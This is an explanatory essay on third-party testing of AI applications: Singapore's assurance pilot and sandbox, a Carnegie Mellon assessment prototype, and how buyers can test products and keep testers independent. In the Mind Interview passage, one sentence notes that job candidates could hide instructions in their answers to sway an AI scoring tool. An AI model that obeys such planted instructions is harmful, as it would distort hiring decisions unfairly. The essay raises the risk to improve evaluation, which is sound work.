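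Some of the choices were not good. Mind Interview sells a tool that scores job candidates' answers to interview questions. The foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025) explains that the tester, Fairly AI, gave invented candidates of different sexes and races identical answers and required impact ratios of at least 0.8. Fairly AI also required good answers to score above the mean and bad answers below it. With equal numbers of each, a tool that gave every good answer 51 out of 100 and every bad answer 49 would pass that second test. The two companies did not test security because the tool is for internal use. But candidates write the answers that the tool reads, so a candidate could hide an instruction in an answer.

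None of the pilot's five published ground rules covers payment. UltraScale is a platform for searching and translating company documents. The foundation's *UltraScale No-code AI-powered RAG Platform* (2025) lists about S$520 in computing costs for its test and notes that the pilot waived expert costs and overhead. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of what a buyer would pay for such a test.

### An assistant for money-laundering alerts

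Tookitaki sells software that helps financial companies detect money laundering. When the software raises an alert, its FinMate assistant writes a summary of the case and answers an investigator's questions. AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) describes how the testing firm Resaro examined both functions. Tookitaki worried that a wrong fact in a summary could lead to a wrong decision, and that staff might use the chatbot to access other customers' personal data.

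Resaro had no real client records, so it created alerts whose facts it already knew. It used 400 of them to test the summaries. Of these, 200 were in English, with a mix of small, medium and large cases, and 100 were in Mandarin. The other 100 contained deliberate faults, such as missing values, misspelt names and negative ages. Resaro also prepared 300 questions for the chatbot, including some the chatbot should refuse.

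The main measures for the summaries were precision and recall. Suppose an alert contains ten key facts, and FinMate's summary states nine facts, of which eight are correct. Its precision is 8 out of 9, or 89%, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Low precision would put false statements on file, while low recall could leave out a crucial payment.

The foundation published a detailed design for this test but not the scores. A bank considering FinMate would have to ask Tookitaki for the scores, which would measure how FinMate handled invented alerts in Tookitaki's own test environment. The bank might learn more by using the published design to repeat the test on 400 of its own old alerts.

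### Summaries of colonoscopy reports

Changi General Hospital in Singapore built an application that reads reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up under American guidelines. The hospital wanted to use it widely without having a person check every summary. The foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the consulting firm SoftServe tested the application on about 100 anonymised past reports, for which medical experts had supplied the correct facts and recommendations.

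SoftServe checked the facts and the recommendations separately and found that the application sometimes made the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. This can happen when more than one criterion leads to the same advice. For example, a patient with many polyps may need an early follow-up even if the application misreads the size of the largest. A test of the recommendations alone would have counted that as a success, though the same mistake could lead to the wrong follow-up date for another patient.

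The scores are confidential to the hospital and SoftServe, but the test had some weaknesses however good they were. SoftServe tested a slightly different version of the application from the original, because the hospital had changed the instructions slightly to make it list the facts in a fixed format. SoftServe also designed a check for contradictions in the experts' answers but did not run it during the pilot, so some apparent errors may have been the experts' own. If the application had made 90 correct recommendations out of 100, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. The hospital and SoftServe acknowledged that 100 documents could not capture the variety of real reports.

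### Time, data and the pilot's conclusions

The published costs are mostly people's time.

| Application | Test material | Reported work |
|---|---|---|
| FinMate | 400 alerts and 300 questions | About 150 hours |
| Colonoscopy summaries | About 100 reports | About 30 hours |
| Unique's investment assistant | 200 samples | 76 hours, plus project management |
| MSD's tool for drafting clinical study reports | One report | About two weeks of approvals and two of testing |

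The last test shows what can happen when the tester can't get the deployer's data. According to the foundation's *Clinical Study Report Authoring* (2025), the drug company MSD spent about two weeks obtaining approvals, and Resaro still received only one report, from a publicly available trial. Resaro could not see the documents from which the tool had written the report, so it reconstructed them from the report. Resaro could catch paragraphs that contradicted the report's tables. But if the tool had invented a detail and used it consistently, the detail could have ended up in Resaro's answer key.

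The main report, published in May 2025, makes four recommendations. Deployers should test the risks that matter for their use, and they should expect to create test data because nobody has the right set ready. Testers should examine the steps inside an application as well as its final output, as SoftServe did, and use AI models as judges only with careful design and human calibration. AI Verify Foundation adds that human experts were critical at every stage. These recommendations are sensible, but the pilot did not compare tested applications with untested ones, so it can't show how much harm the tests prevented.

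### The sandbox and accreditation in 2026

The organisers turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Changi General Hospital took part again, this time with a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and doses.

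On 18 May 2026 Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, announced a programme to accredit AI testers, which participants in the pilot had asked for. In the foundation's *What's next?*, they also called for standards under which two testers of the same system would reach the same result. Accreditation alone won't achieve that while each pair chooses its own risks, data and measures.

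### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

Rachel Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have tried to standardise the assessment process instead of the test. Their four-part prototype, described in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, includes a responsibility matrix that sets out what leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected people should contribute, from choosing the problem to monitoring the finished system. The assessor then interviews people in these roles and collects data, code and documents.

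The third part is a rubric with four levels: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. The assessor rates both the process and the outcome for each topic. For example, one topic is whether the system suits the organisation's work. A team gets the lowest process rating if it never considered how people do the job today, and the lowest outcome rating if the old way is better than the AI system. The last part is a report template with recommendations and an overall grade. One of the four possible grades means the assessor had too little access to judge.

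The researchers tried the prototype on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed four people about a private company's tool for tagging business documents and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The company had already abandoned its tool. One interviewee said the tool came from pressure on the business to show it was doing something with AI, and another called it "something that no one was asking for". An accuracy test probably wouldn't have shown this. At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people afterwards but had no way of finding out.

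In these trials, the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance figures or documents, so they have not yet tested the half of the rubric that rates outcomes. They also used interviews about the tagging tool to design the rubric and then applied it to the same tool. They did not interview anyone who needed housing.

Six experts judged the prototype after a ten-minute presentation. Five worked, or had worked, for large financial or car companies, and one for a non-profit. Most found the prototype sound, and one valued the separation of process from outcome because people often fight over which to examine. But three thought assessors' skills or differing judgements could lead to errors. One called the framework too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. One expert could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with submitting to such an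 assessment, because internal teams know the business better. The accounting firm PwC, which tested two banks' applications in Singapore, could benefit if companies adopt methods like this one, and it sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

### Fit and comparability

Unique, which sells an investment research assistant to banks, already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when it joined the pilot, but a bank would still need to know how often the assistant was right. The testing firm QuantPi checked this using about 100 real, anonymised samples and 100 altered ones, measuring how closely the assistant's answers resembled the correct ones in meaning.

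The results were hard to use. The foundation's *Investment Research Assistant* (2025) reports low statistical significance and no comparable case for judging whether a score of 0.4 was good or bad. The insurer looking to buy a claims assistant could solve the second problem by having its clerks decide the same past claims as the assistant. It might then find that the clerks wrongly refused 3% of the claims and the assistant 2%.

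Standard tests are better for comparing many products. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe how the US standards agency NIST ran seven applications from five organisations through three shared scenarios. Two of the scenarios were about television spoilers and meal planning, so the insurer would learn little from them about refused claims. Resaro promotes a compromise in which testers choose quality indicators for each use but score them all on a five-level scale. That makes reports easier to read, though a level 4 for legal research may have little in common with a level 4 for insurance claims.

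A buyer only needs to compare the products on its shortlist. The insurer could run the same 500 old claims through each of the three assistants it is considering. If preparing the claims took 100 hours and testing each assistant took 20, the comparison would take 160 hours. That is far more work than reading three certificates, but probably not much for an insurer that is about to let software refuse claims.

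The results would expire sooner than a three-year certificate. *Unique AI Investment Insights Agent*, LatticeFlow AI's assessment of a Unique product, names the exact version tested, so a bank can at least check whether it runs that one. Retesting should cost less than the first test because the insurer already has the claims and correct answers. FinMate's direct costs were only S$290, partly because use of a language model was free. If the vendor sees the same claims every time, it may adjust the assistant to suit them, so the insurer should keep some claims secret and replace others each year.

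The insurer can do this only if it can legally share customers' medical details with the tester. Deleting the details afterwards protects customers but makes the test harder to recheck. In the UltraScale test, the testing firm deleted the results as well as the data, so nobody can verify its work.

On balance, a test on the buyer's own use deserves more weight than a certificate when the buyer decides whether the product works well enough. The certificate is better evidence of how the vendor will handle future changes. A small buyer with a low-risk use may reasonably settle for the certificate and a short trial.

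### When the buyer wants a yes

Some of the buyer's own people may want a good result as much as the vendor does. The insurer's claims director, for instance, may have promised the board savings by the autumn. A tester who reports to that director has a reason to choose easy claims for the test or describe a bad result gently, even if the vendor pays the tester nothing.

The pilot's rule that testers come from another organisation doesn't solve this. The foundation's *Productivity Co-pilot* (2025) describes the firm that tested a Singapore government agency's assistant as the agency's "industry partner". The firm may have done good work, but it had a relationship to protect. A university or civil society group, which Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) counts among independent assessors, would have less to lose by reporting failure, but the deployer would still have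 to give it access.

Kim and colleagues define a third party as somebody outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a colleague from another department could qualify. They also want assessors to recommend improvements and check later whether the organisation made them. That may help the organisation, but the assessor would then be partly judging the results of its own advice, which ISO/IEC 42006 is meant to prevent among certifiers.

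The insurer could have its risk committee hire the tester and set the highest acceptable rate of wrong refusals before anyone sees a score. The committee should receive the full report at the same time as the claims director. An insurer too small for a risk committee might turn to its reinsurer, which covers part of its losses and would want to know if the assistant paid false claims. But a reinsurer loses nothing when the assistant refuses a valid claim. A consumer group or an ombudsman would be a better choice to check refusals, by choosing a sample and deciding which customers the insurer should have paid.
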